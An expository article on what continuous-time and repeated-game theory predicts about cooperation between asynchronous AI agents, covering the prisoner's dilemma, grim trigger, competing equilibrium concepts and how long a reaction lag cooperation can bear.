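# What continuous-time game theory predicts about cooperation among asynchronous AI agents

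## Background: repeated games, clocks and AI agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what others choose. In most of its models of cooperation, players move in rounds. They all choose at the same moment, learn the outcome, and then start the next round. In continuous-time models, a player may act at any moment, and the others respond when they can. Economists developed many of these models to study firms racing to enter a market or win a patent, and AI agents now interact under much the same conditions.

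Suppose that two AI agents, A and B, work for different companies and send queries to the same database server. If both keep to a moderate rate, both finish their work quickly. Either can start or stop flooding the server at any moment. Flooding speeds up an agent's own jobs and slows down the other's, but if both do it, both do worse than if both had held back. Neither agent sees the other's queries, so if B starts flooding, A finds out only when its own answers begin to arrive late, say two seconds afterwards. Until then, B gains at A's expense and A has no reason to respond. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) simulates this kind of lag. Two language-model agents interact through a server, and when one changes its action, the change takes effect and becomes visible to the other only after a fixed delay.

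### The prisoner's dilemma, once and by the second

Take away the clock first and let each agent choose only once. Game theorists would say that an agent "cooperates" if it keeps to the moderate rate and "defects" if it floods the server. The words are labels for the two actions and imply nothing about motives. The payoffs, with A's given first, might be these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
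| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are usually labelled T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's" payoff of cooperating with a defector (0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the story about two prisoners. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Many treatments also require that R be at least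 the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Even agents with nearly the same goal can have a bad outcome as their only equilibrium. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as the weaker of their two contributions. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 and wants the service to be good, but gets a modest bonus for picking the lower level. The bonus is large enough that each agent keeps undercutting the other by a step, so the only equilibrium has both at zero. Each earns 2 there, compared with 9 if both had picked the top level.

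In real time, the numbers in the table become flow payoffs, which an agent earns per second for as long as the current pair of actions lasts. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paid people this way in a laboratory experiment, where paired players could each switch freely between cooperation and defection for 60 seconds. Over a minute at the table's rates, the database agents earn 180 points each if they cooperate throughout and 60 each if they defect throughout. Suppose A starts flooding the server after 30 seconds, B follows two seconds later, and neither stops. A earns 90 points in the first half-minute, 10 in the two seconds before B responds and 28 in the rest, for a total of 128. B earns 118. Both would have earned 180 if they had kept cooperating. But if A waits until second 58 to start flooding, B has no time to respond, and A earns 184.

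### Repetition, with and without a known end

B cannot respond to a defection in the one-shot game, but it can in a repeated game, provided that the future matters enough. Game theorists express how much it matters with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a point in the next round is worth δ points now. Treating δ as the probability of a next round instead makes little mathematical difference.

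Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which means each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is ½ or more. If δ is the chance of another round, the game needs an expected length of at least two rounds, which is a weak requirement.

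A threat supports cooperation only if the player who makes it would want to carry it out. Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, because it requires strategies to be best replies only along the path that play takes. Subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965, requires them to be best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once someone has defected, both agents expect defection for ever, and defecting is the best reply to that. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, generally fails. Suppose δ is 0.9 and A defects once by accident. If B retaliates as tit for tat requires, A retaliates in turn, and the two alternate in exploiting each other, which earns B about 26 points. B would earn 30 by ignoring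 the accident and returning to mutual cooperation, so B does better by departing from tit for tat.

Patience makes cooperation possible, but it also makes many other outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, nearly every feasible average payoff above each player's guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough. An agent can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. So the database agents could settle on 3 each, or A could flood the server every fourth round while B does not retaliate, leaving A with an average of 3.5 and B with 2.25. B would accept this under the threat of getting 1 per round for ever. Both could also defect in every round. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this range of equilibria a problem, since the theorem doesn't help a player choose among them.

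All of this assumes that the players never know a round is the last. Suppose instead that both agents know the game has exactly ten rounds. No rounds follow round ten, so the agents treat it as a one-shot game and both defect. In round nine, each knows the other will defect in round ten regardless, so cooperating gains nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This is called backward induction, and it leaves each agent with 10 points instead of the 30 each would get if both cooperated throughout.

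Cooperation unravels one round at a time. If both agents plan to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, each can expect 28 points. An agent that starts defecting one round sooner gets 24 points for the first eight rounds, 5 for the ninth and 1 for the tenth, for a total of 30. Once both agents plan to defect from round nine, the first to start a round earlier again gains 2 points. The same incentive applies at each earlier round until no cooperation is left.

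Backward induction predicts defection in every round of a hundred-round game, just as it does in a ten-round game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument applies even if the players don't know the exact length, as long as both know some upper limit on it. But each player must be certain that the other reasons this way, and must remain certain even after, say, seven rounds of cooperation that the theory says could not have happened. In laboratory experiments, people rarely defect in every round.

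### Continuous time, asynchronous moves and delayed reaction

The situation of the agents at the database differs from the ten-round game in three ways. They can act at any moment, so time is continuous. Their moves are asynchronous, meaning that one agent acts while the other's earlier choice still stands. Each also reacts to the other only after a lag. Any of these features can occur without the others, and their effects differ, though the term "real time" can blur them together.

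Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, produced continuous time without reaction delay in a laboratory. Their subjects had to decide when to enter a market. Because people cannot react instantly, the software froze the game clock whenever one of them acted. The other could think for as long as necessary, and the reply took effect as soon as the clock restarted, so no game time passed between move and reply. Subjects did not have to take turns, because both could act at every instant. Calford's blog post *Continuous vs. Discrete Time* calls this setting "perfectly continuous time". It calls the ordinary setting, in which people may act whenever they like but need about half a second to respond, "inertial continuous time". Inertia is anything that keeps a player's action fixed for a while, such as a slow reaction. In the experiment, as the lag grew relative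 to the length of the game, behaviour moved away from the perfectly continuous benchmark and towards that of discrete time, where players choose simultaneously at fixed dates.

David Hume gave a much older example of asynchronous moves without continuous time. Two farmers have corn that ripens on different days. One must decide today whether to help with his neighbour's harvest, and the neighbour decides tomorrow whether to return the favour. Each makes only one decision, and the second farmer knows without delay exactly what the first one did. With the payoffs above, the second farmer does better by refusing whether he received help (5 rather than 3) or not (1 rather than 0). The first farmer foresees this and doesn't help either. Letting one player see the other's move before choosing is therefore not enough to produce cooperation in a single exchange.

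Delay can occur in a game of simultaneous rounds. Despite its name, the "Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma" that Nishimoto and colleagues gave their agents is close to this case, since both models choose at the same moment, once a second, with a further delay added. With a lag of five seconds, an agent that defects on a cooperator collects 5 points a second instead of 3 for at least five seconds before any response can take effect. Every game in simultaneous rounds contains some delay, because nobody can respond to a defection before the next round. Friedman and Oprea used this to impose a reaction lag of 7.5 seconds, by dividing their 60-second games into eight subperiods. Theorists usually state the lag τ as a fraction of the whole game, which in this case is 0.125.

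A model's assumptions about timing can determine whether cooperation survives. *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) simulates players on a 99 by 99 grid who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy whichever neighbour scores best. Martin Nowak and Robert May had found that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in such a world, but their program updated every player at the same instant. When Huberman and Glance let the players update one at a time, a single defector in a grid of cooperators was enough to turn the whole grid to defection within about a hundred generations. When they kept the asynchronous updating but had the players rely on out-of-date scores, cooperation came back, and more of it survived with longer delays. Asynchrony and delay therefore had opposite effects here, which treating them as one thing would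 have hidden. The result does not carry over to agents that weigh up the future, because these players only imitate, and in later simulations cooperation also survived asynchronous updating when the copying was partly random.

### Competing predictions for a game of known length

Suppose the two agents share the server for exactly 60 seconds, and both know this. Friedman and Oprea found that existing theory gives three incompatible predictions for such a game.

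If real time is just a series of very short rounds, backward induction predicts that the agents will defect throughout. If they need at least half a second to react, for example, the minute divides into 120 rounds. The agents defect in the last round, and therefore in every earlier one, so each ends up with 60 points. Faster agents would play more rounds but still defect in all of them.

*Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) predicts cooperation throughout, for 180 points each. It too begins with rounds, but it makes the grid of possible dates "infinitely fine", and in the limit there is no last round. If an agent defects at any moment before the end, the other still has time to respond. As *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) explains, backward induction then has no last round to start from. This alone only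 removes the argument for defection. To predict cooperation, Simon and Stinchcombe also have to limit how often a player may switch and exclude strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod gave a third answer in 1993, when they showed that nearly any outcome that gives each agent at least 60 points can be an equilibrium, including full cooperation. In their model, a player must hold each action for a short time, and a strategy counts as good enough if it falls only slightly short of the best reply. This folk theorem emerges as the holding time and the permitted shortfall shrink to zero, even though the players know when the game will end.

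These results are mathematically consistent with one another. They differ in how they take the reaction lag to zero and in whether they assume a player may ignore a very small gain. With a half-second lag, A can gain at most one point on top of 180 by defecting just before the end. The backward induction argument holds only if A takes that point and B expects A to take it. Friedman and Oprea's subjects mostly cooperated until the last few seconds, which is evidence against the prediction of defection throughout, though human subjects may not be a good guide to how software behaves.

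The predictions differ on whether two self-interested AI agents can safely share a server or should be expected to overload it, which matters to anyone deploying them. But cooperation between agents is not always welcome. In the early 1990s, a computerised system let American airlines change their fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea report that, according to the US Department of Justice, this helped the airlines cooperate to keep fares high, which cost consumers up to 2 billion dollars.

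## What players can do when reaction is instant

In a game played in rounds, grim trigger is easy to carry out. If A defects in round seven, B defects from round eight on. Continuous time has no next round. Suppose A starts flooding the server at second 30 and B notices without any delay. B cannot respond at second 30, because its choice for that moment can depend only on what happened before it. B has to respond later, but there is no first moment after second 30 at which to punish. Whatever moment B picks, an earlier one was available, since 30.01 comes before 30.1 and 30.001 comes before that.

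Bergin and MacLeod (*Continuous Time Repeated Games*, 1993) and Simon and Stinchcombe had to solve this problem before they could predict anything about the prisoner's dilemma. They solved it in different ways, which is partly why their predictions differ.

### Strategies that do not determine what happens

A strategy for continuous time has to specify what a player does at each moment t, given everything that happened before t. Grim trigger can be written this way without mentioning a first moment of punishment. The player cooperates at time 0, and at any later time t cooperates if both players have cooperated at every moment before t, and otherwise defects. This rule gives a definite instruction for every history, but Bergin and MacLeod found that it doesn't determine what two players will do if both follow it. Panov (2022) retells their example in *Agreements of Continuous-Time Games*.

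The obvious way for both agents to follow the rule is to cooperate forever, but they also follow it if they cooperate up to and including second 10 and defect at every moment after that. At any moment up to second 10, both have always cooperated before, so the rule requires cooperation. At any later moment, even second 10.001, both have already been defecting for some time, so the rule requires defection. Cooperation ends for no reason, although neither agent ever breaks the rule. This is possible because the defection has no first moment. In a game played in rounds, there would have to be a first round of defection, and the rule would still have required cooperation in that round.

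Both agents could switch just after any second t of a 60-second game, not only second 10. Each would then earn 3 points a second until t and 1 point a second afterwards, or 60 + 2t in total, so the same pair of strategies is consistent with any payoff from 60 to 180. The usual definition of equilibrium therefore can't be applied, because an equilibrium is a pair of best replies and nobody can tell whether a strategy is a best reply without knowing what it earns.

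*Continuous Time Game Theory* (Stinchcombe, 2013) traces the trouble to the fact that the real numbers are not well-ordered. A set is well-ordered if every non-empty part of it has a smallest member. The whole numbers are well-ordered, so every round has a next round. When time is measured in real numbers, even a lone player's plan may not determine what it does. Suppose an agent starts with a query rate of zero and plans always to use the highest rate it has used so far. It could stay at zero for ever, or it could jump to any other rate after second 10 and stay there. Either way, it would be following its plan at every moment.

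Other strategies lead to no outcome. *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games* (Kamada and Rao, 2023) gives an example in which each player plans to act at time 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but only if nobody has acted yet. Acting at time 1/5 breaks the plan, because the players should already have acted at 1/6, and never acting breaks it too. Stinchcombe gives a case that looks more like ordinary strategic behaviour. One player wants to do the opposite of what the second has just been doing, and the second wants to copy the first. If they played in rounds, they would cycle through the four combinations of actions. In continuous time there are no rounds to set the speed of the cycle, and every possible path of play contradicts the strategies at every moment after the start.

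Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2008), in *Trees and extensive forms*, later worked out which game trees give every combination of strategies exactly one outcome, and found that those for decision problems in continuous time do not. Real programs avoid this problem because they always take some time to respond. But economists measure the effect of a lag by comparing it with instant reaction, so they need to know what happens when players react instantly.

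### Ever finer grids and a limit on switching

Simon and Stinchcombe define the outcome of a continuous-time game as the limit of its outcomes when played in rounds. They place the game on a grid of dates, where every date has a next one and each pair of strategies leads to exactly one outcome. Then they make the grid finer and finer. They admit only strategies whose outcomes approach the same limit for every sequence of grids as the gaps between dates shrink.

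Two grim triggers pass this test. Both agents cooperate at every date whether the grid has one, ten or a thousand dates per second, so in the limit they cooperate throughout. The paths on which cooperation ends for no reason disappear, because defection on a grid must have a first date. If A does defect at second 30, B responds at second 31 on the one-second grid, at 30.1 on a grid of tenths and at 30.001 on a grid of thousandths. In the limit, B also switches at second 30, but after A.

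The model therefore needs histories in which several moves can follow one another at a single moment. Rosu (2006), in *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time*, needs something similar to model a market in which traders post offers and react at once when another trader leaves. Rosu gives a moment several layers, so the next stage of the game can take place without time passing, and calls this stopping the clock. Calford and Oprea stopped a real clock by freezing the game after each move.

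Not every strategy has a limit in continuous time. If two agents play tit for tat on a grid of dates and agent A defects once by accident, they then alternate between exploiter and victim at every date. As the grid gets finer, they switch more often, and the path of play does not converge. Stinchcombe calls this "chattering". It also occurs in matching pennies, where one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In the only equilibrium outcome, both players choose at random at every date, and no path in ordinary time corresponds to that outcome.

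To exclude such behaviour, Simon and Stinchcombe impose three conditions, which Kamada and Rao restate:

- For any finite stretch of time, there is a maximum number of moves that the strategy can have a player make, whatever the others do.
- If the others stop moving, the strategy leads to exactly one path, and that path contains finitely many moves in any finite stretch of time.
- A player responds in the same way to two histories that contain the same moves at very slightly different times.

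The last condition, on timing, is needed only to connect continuous time with the grids. The limit on moves and the requirement of a single path already give every pair of strategies a unique outcome. The timing condition is also the easiest to break without noticing. For example, an agent violates it by accepting a switch at exactly second 20 but punishing one at second 20.001.

### Inertia that shrinks to zero

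Bergin and MacLeod restrict how quickly a strategy can respond, without using a grid. A strategy has inertia if, for every time t and every history before t, there is some positive ε and some action x such that the player takes x from t until t + ε, whatever the others do in that interval. ε may depend on t and on the history, and it has no fixed minimum. *A model of strategic behaviour in repeated games* (1992) already used commitments of this kind, whose length varies with how play develops.

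With inertia, one can construct the path of play piece by piece. Starting at time 0, A and B each keep their action fixed for some interval, so both actions are known until the shorter interval ends. The history up to that point then determines their next actions and the next interval, and so on. If the intervals become so short that infinitely many fit before some moment, the history up to that moment is still known, and the construction continues from there. Each pair of inertial strategies therefore leads to exactly one path.

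The grim trigger from Bergin and MacLeod's example has no inertia. Suppose both agents have cooperated until second 30. Under the rule, B cooperates at second 30 but defects immediately afterwards if A floods the server at that moment. In any interval starting at second 30, however short, B's action depends on what A does in that interval. A grim trigger with a delay does have inertia, for example if B starts to defect a hundredth of a second after A does.

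But then A has a hundredth of a second in which to exploit B. As Rosu observes, inertia solves one problem but creates another, because other players can exploit it. Imposing the same fixed inertia on everyone would not help, since that amounts to playing in discrete time. Bergin and MacLeod therefore enlarge the set of strategies to include the limits of sequences in which responses come faster and faster. This allows a grim trigger that punishes instantly. It is the limit of delayed grim triggers as the delay goes to zero, and its outcome is the limit of their outcomes.

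This also gives them a way to recognise an equilibrium. According to a result that Rosu takes over from Bergin and MacLeod, a pair of these limiting strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when the inertial strategies that approach it are ε-equilibria, with an ε that goes to zero along the way. An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than ε by deviating. (This ε is an amount of payoff, while the ε in the definition of inertia is a length of time.)

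### What the folk theorem allows

Suppose both database agents in the prisoner's dilemma use grim triggers with a delay of δ seconds. An agent gains most by defecting δ seconds before the end, when the other has no time to respond. This earns it an extra 2δ points, or 0.02 points if the delay is a hundredth of a second. The gain shrinks to zero as the delay does, so cooperating for the whole 60 seconds is an exact equilibrium in the limit.

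The same threat supports the many other outcomes in Bergin and MacLeod's folk theorem, and Panov describes the paths that lead to them. In a game of known length, a path can be an equilibrium outcome if, at every moment, each player's remaining payoff is at least what it would get from mutual defection until the end. With 20 seconds left, for example, each database agent must still expect at least 20 points.

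Suppose A floods the server for the first second of every four while B keeps to the moderate rate throughout. Over a minute, A earns 210 points and B earns 135. When A starts its last burst, with four seconds to go, B expects to earn nothing for one second and then 3 points a second for three seconds, for a total of 9. Defecting would earn it only 4, so B accepts the arrangement. If A flooded in the last second of every four instead, the totals would be the same, but the arrangement would fail because B would expect to earn nothing in the final second and could get 1 point by defecting.

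Mutual defection for the full minute also satisfies the condition, as do paths on which the agents cooperate for a while and then stop. In this theory, instant reaction makes cooperation possible in a game with a known end but doesn't make it likely.

Grim trigger can fail if the agents can talk to each other. Once A has defected, both would be better off agreeing to forget it and cooperate again. If A expects B to agree, the threat of punishment won't deter A from defecting. Bergin and MacLeod also studied this problem, first in *Renegotiation Proof Equilibria in Continuous Time Games* (1989), which defines equilibria that withstand such renegotiation. According to Friedman and Oprea, the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma holds even with this stricter requirement.

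### Counting the switches that remain

Simon and Stinchcombe reach a much more definite conclusion, that both agents cooperate throughout. They delete weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Each deletion can make other strategies weakly dominated, so they repeat the process until none are left to delete. Each agent can switch only a limited number of times, and Bigoni and colleagues sketch the argument by considering how many switches each has left.

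An agent that is cooperating and has no switches left cannot respond to anything the other agent does, so the other agent does best to defect and earn 5 points a second until the end. If A were defecting with one switch left and used it to return to cooperation, it would be in this position, and B would exploit it. A therefore never uses its last switch to return to cooperation.

Next, suppose that both are cooperating, that each has one switch left and that 20 seconds remain. If A defects, B sees it and instantly defects too, so A earns 5 points a second for no time at all. Both have now used their last switch and are stuck with mutual defection, and A earns 20 points in the remaining time instead of 60. A loses nothing by waiting, because if B defects first, A can respond just as quickly. Both agents therefore cooperate until the end. This holds however little time remains, because the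 game has no last moment.

Finally, suppose both agents are defecting and each has two switches left. A can switch to cooperation as an offer. If B doesn't join in, A immediately uses its other switch to return to defection and loses nothing. If B joins in, each has one switch left, and both cooperate until the end. B therefore gains by accepting, because it earns 3 points a second instead of 1. Making the offer can only help A, so continuing to defect is weakly dominated. With more switches, the agents can make and withdraw more offers.

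This argument also uses backward induction, but it starts from the last switch instead of the last round and leads to cooperation instead of defection.

### How much depends on each premise

The limit on switches can be any finite number, say a million, but there must be one, because the argument starts from the last switch. It is unclear where this limit would come from in practice. A real program can switch only so many times in a minute because each switch takes time, but then it also reacts with a lag, which the model assumes away. Stinchcombe mentions penalizing each switch so heavily that nobody would want to switch infinitely many times, but then a player loses something by offering to cooperate. Kamada and Rao object that a fixed limit excludes some sensible strategies. In one of their examples, an oil refinery processes each batch when a well delivers it. The number of times the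 refinery acts depends on how many batches the well delivers, so no limit set in advance is always high enough.

The two agents also need enough switches left at the right time. If both are defecting, and A has one switch left while B has five, A will not risk its last one, so it will not respond when B offers to cooperate. Bigoni and colleagues list mutual defection with unequal numbers of switches left as one position where play could end. The prediction of full cooperation applies to agents that start with more switches than they need and don't waste them.

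Each agent must also see what the other does, at once and without error. The agents at the database don't see each other's queries, and a slow answer may have nothing to do with them. When actions vary by degree, even perfect observation may not reveal who started a conflict. Panov imagines two players who have agreed to choose zero, but will each match the highest number either has chosen so far. If one player steadily raises its number and the other keeps pace, the record looks the same whichever player led.

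The assumption of no lag matters most near the end of the game. An agent that reacts after δ seconds cannot punish anything that happens in the last δ seconds. Simon and Stinchcombe acknowledge this when they write, in a remark that Bigoni and colleagues quote, that games in continuous time have counterparts played in rounds as long as payoffs don't depend much on what others do near the end. Taken strictly, their theory predicts no late drop in cooperation. Cooperation did drop in the last seconds of Friedman and Oprea's experiment, which suggests that people take advantage of the lag when the end is near. Friedman and Oprea still considered their data broadly consistent with Simon and Stinchcombe's model, since cooperation was so high before the drop.

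Without the deletion of weakly dominated strategies, the prediction is no longer unique. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever happens, neither gains by cooperating, so mutual defection throughout is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Simon and Stinchcombe rule it out because an agent loses nothing by offering to cooperate when reaction is instant. With any lag, however small, this argument for a unique outcome fails. Suppose A takes a hundredth of a second to withdraw an offer that B has ignored. A earns 0 points a second instead of 1 during that time, so it loses a hundredth of a point. Against an agent that never cooperates, A does slightly better by making no offer, so making one no longer weakly dominates permanent defection. The argument that cooperation is possible is much less sensitive to lag, because a small lag gives a defector only a small gain.

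### Fine grids and the order of limits

Simon and Stinchcombe also asked how closely their model matches games with very short rounds. They answered with two theorems about ε-subgame perfect equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating after any history.

One theorem goes from grids to continuous time. It considers a sequence of ever finer grids, each with an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium, where ε goes to zero as the grids get finer. If these equilibria converge, in a sense that Simon and Stinchcombe make precise, to a pair of strategies in continuous time, then that pair is an exact equilibrium of the continuous game. The other theorem goes from continuous time to grids and holds under weak conditions. For any subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous time and any positive ε, every sufficiently fine grid has an ε-subgame perfect equilibrium within ε of the continuous-time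 equilibrium.

Neither theorem guarantees an exact equilibrium on the grid, and the prisoner's dilemma has none that resembles cooperation. Suppose the database agents can act every Δ seconds and both use grim trigger. Defecting at the last date gains an agent 2Δ points, or 0.2 points with ten dates per second. The agents can cooperate for the whole minute if they ignore gains of up to 0.2 points, but if they take every gain, however small, backward induction leads to mutual defection.

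The result therefore depends on whether ε or Δ goes to zero first. If ε stays fixed while the grid gets finer, 2Δ eventually falls below ε, and cooperation, worth 180 points to each player, becomes an ε-equilibrium. Cooperation then survives in the limit as ε shrinks and the grid is refined further. If ε instead goes to zero on a fixed grid, only mutual defection remains, at 60 points each. This holds for every grid, so refining the grid afterwards still gives 60. Anyone modeling continuous time has to choose one of these orders, and the mathematics alone is not enough to determine which one describes a given pair of agents.

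Stinchcombe shows the same thing within a single game by using infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The dates of the game are an infinitesimal step dt apart. In Stinchcombe's version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperate with each other earn 3 per unit of time and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns 4, so defecting at the last date gains exactly dt. In an exact equilibrium the agents get only the payoff from mutual defection. But if they disregard gains up to some infinitesimal ε larger than dt, the folk theorem holds. Grim trigger then supports full cooperation, and every other feasible payoff that gives each agent at least what mutual defection would can also be supported.

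Stinchcombe extends the same reasoning beyond the prisoner's dilemma to two firms that sell an identical product, where the cheaper one gets all the customers. If they set prices once, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost. On the infinitesimal grid, both can charge the monopoly price throughout, under the threat that both will drop to cost permanently if either deviates. This is an ε-equilibrium whenever ε exceeds the monopoly profit earned in one step of length dt. Customers are worse off when the firms cooperate in this way.

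Kamada and Rao regard a continuous-time model and a fine grid as different models that need not have the same implications, and they do not think the continuous-time model has to be judged by how well it matches the grid. They see no general reason to find either more plausible. The question is more concrete for software, where a program will take a gain of 0.2 points if it compares total payoffs to the last decimal place, but not if it ignores differences of less than a point.

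### Later definitions

Economists have since tried to use fewer restrictions. *The folk theorem revisited* (Bergin, 2006) lets players respond instantly but imposes some inertia after they change their own action. *Repeated games in continuous time as extensive form games* (Alós-Ferrer and Kern, 2015) builds the necessary conditions into the game, so players may use any strategy the game allows and every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome. These strategies are equivalent to a particular class of strategies in the simpler formulation that caused the problem, so the definition of the game now imposes the restriction that was previously placed on the players.

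Kamada and Rao study games with random elements, such as a fluctuating price. Both of the older remedies can be too strict for these games. In one example, players decide when to cut trees whose volume changes randomly. However short an interval one picks after a harvest, the players might want to cut again within it, which rules out a fixed period of inertia that doesn't depend on what chance will do next. The number of harvests also has no upper limit, which rules out a cap on the number of moves.

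Kamada and Rao propose two other conditions. A strategy is "traceable" if there is always a path consistent with it when the other players make no further moves. It is "frictional" if it never leads a player to move infinitely often in a finite time, though the number of moves can depend on chance and on the other players. If all players' strategies meet both conditions, there is exactly one path of play with probability one. These conditions are looser than Simon and Stinchcombe's, allowing every strategy that theirs allow and some others. Inertia and Kamada and Rao's conditions each allow some strategies that the other excludes. A further condition ensures that expected payoffs exist, which they may not when players react to one another and to chance at the same time.

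Panov starts from an agreement between the players instead of trying to work out what an arbitrary pair of strategies would lead to. The agreement specifies a path for both players and, for each possible deviation, the path they should follow afterwards. It also covers deviations from those paths, and so on for any finite number of successive deviations. A player's strategy is a plan for departing from the agreement while the other player sticks to it. The agreement is self-enforcing if no such plan is ever profitable.

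This removes the difficulty in Bergin and MacLeod's example. Suppose the agents agree to cooperate throughout and to defect forever after any deviation. Both could start to defect just after second 10 only by deviating together. An agreement only has to cover deviations by one player at a time, so this path never arises. If A alone starts to defect at second 10, B starts to defect immediately afterwards. A earns 5 points a second only at a single instant, which adds nothing to its total. The agreement is self-enforcing even though both agents know when the game will end.

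An agreement to defect throughout is also self-enforcing. An agreement to cooperate no matter what the other does is not, because either agent could defect without being punished. Panov finds exactly the same outcomes for the finite prisoner's dilemma as Bergin and MacLeod did, but without restricting the players' strategies, so their folk theorem does not depend on inertia. In Panov's interpretation, however, the players coordinate on a complete agreement before the game begins. Two database agents from different companies may have had no chance to do that, and if one expects cooperation while the other expects mutual defection, they are not in equilibrium.

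## How long a reaction lag cooperation can bear

Real agents need time to respond to a defection, and the defector gains until they do. If an agent responds too slowly, its rival does better by defecting than by cooperating. The longest lag that cooperation can bear is easiest to calculate when nobody knows when the relationship will end, because the incentive to defect is then the same at every moment. If the end is known, the incentive grows as the end approaches.

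Suppose the two database agents share the server until one company moves its agent elsewhere. The move is equally likely in any second, however long they have already shared it. Each agent sees every change in the other's query rate without error, but its reply takes effect only after a fixed lag τ.

### The threshold

In continuous time, a rate r replaces the discount factor δ. It is the sum of the agent's discount rate and the chance per second that the relationship ends. A point due in t seconds is worth e^(−rt) points now. On the timescale of software, the discount rate hardly matters. At 5 percent a year, waiting an hour lowers the value of a point by about six millionths, whereas a relationship that lasts an hour on average has a 63 percent chance of ending within an hour.

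Both agents play grim trigger. If A cooperates forever, it expects R/r. If A defects, it earns T until B's reply takes effect and P from then on. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/r ≥ (T/r)(1 − e^(−rτ)) + (P/r)e^(−rτ).

Multiplying by r and collecting terms gives e^(−rτ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Taking logarithms gives the longest lag that cooperation can bear:

τ ≤ (1/r) ln[(T − P)/(T − R)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fraction in square brackets is 4/2, whose logarithm is 0.693, so the bound is 0.693/r. Suppose the agents don't discount. If the relationship lasts one minute on average, r is 1/60 per second and the lag can be up to 42 seconds. If it lasts an hour on average, the lag can be up to 42 minutes. In both cases e^(−rτ) is the probability that the relationship outlasts the lag, so A gains by defecting only if the relationship will probably end before B's reply takes effect.

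A two-second lag is far below the bound. With that lag, in a relationship that averages one minute, A expects 180 points from cooperating and 68 from defecting. Defecting is worth 154 points with a 30-second lag and the same as cooperating with a 42-second lag.

The same condition holds for a game played in rounds, if each round lasts as long as the lag and δ is e^(−rτ). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ must be at least ½. In *Time Flies*, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris find that δ must exceed ¼ when the payoffs are 5, 4, 1 and 0. In continuous time, that extra point for mutual cooperation doubles the bound on the lag, to 83 seconds in a relationship that lasts one minute on average.

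The payoff S does not appear in the condition, because a defector never receives it. T and P both matter a good deal. Friedman and Oprea used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, all with R at 10 and S at 0. Their games had a known end, but the same payoffs in an open-ended relationship averaging one minute would give these bounds:

| Version | T | P | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 4 | 55 seconds |
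| Mix-a | 18 | 4 | 34 seconds |
| Mix-b | 14 | 8 | 24 seconds |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 13 seconds |

Raising P shortens the bound because mutual defection is then a milder punishment.

No strategy can extend the bound, because no threat can leave a defector worse off than grim trigger does. An agent that always defects gets T until the other responds and at least P afterwards, whatever the other does. More forgiving strategies can also work if the punishment lasts long enough. Suppose B answers a defection by flooding the server for a fixed time, after which both return to the moderate rate. In a relationship that averages one minute, the punishment has to last just over 2 seconds if B's lag is 2 seconds, but 63 seconds if the lag is 30 seconds. Friedman and Oprea's subjects seem to have followed a similar rule, which Friedman and Oprea describe as a strategy of returning to cooperation only after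 the other player has lost whatever it gained by defecting.

Grim trigger also punishes a defection that has already stopped, which a strategy that responds only to the other agent's current action can miss. One of Friedman and Oprea's subjects defected and switched back before the other player reacted, which earned a fraction of a cent. The subject then did this many times within a few seconds, until the other player defected. Each defection earns an extra T − R for every second it lasts, so it is worth more against a slow opponent. An agent that takes 20 seconds to respond could lose 60 points to a single defection, while the other gains 40. To deter this, the agent has to keep a record of what the other did and respond to it.

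### When one agent is slower than the other

Friedman and Oprea assume that both players have the same lag, which is reasonable for two students at similar computers. AI agents' lags can differ much more. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares the speed of more than 250 models, Celeris-1 takes 0.69 seconds to begin its answer and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 140 seconds, about 200 times as long.

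An agent that defects earns T until its rival responds, so its gain from defecting depends on the rival's lag, not its own. The faster agent therefore has more to gain. Rosu's observation that other players can exploit inertia applies especially to the slower agent, which has more of it.

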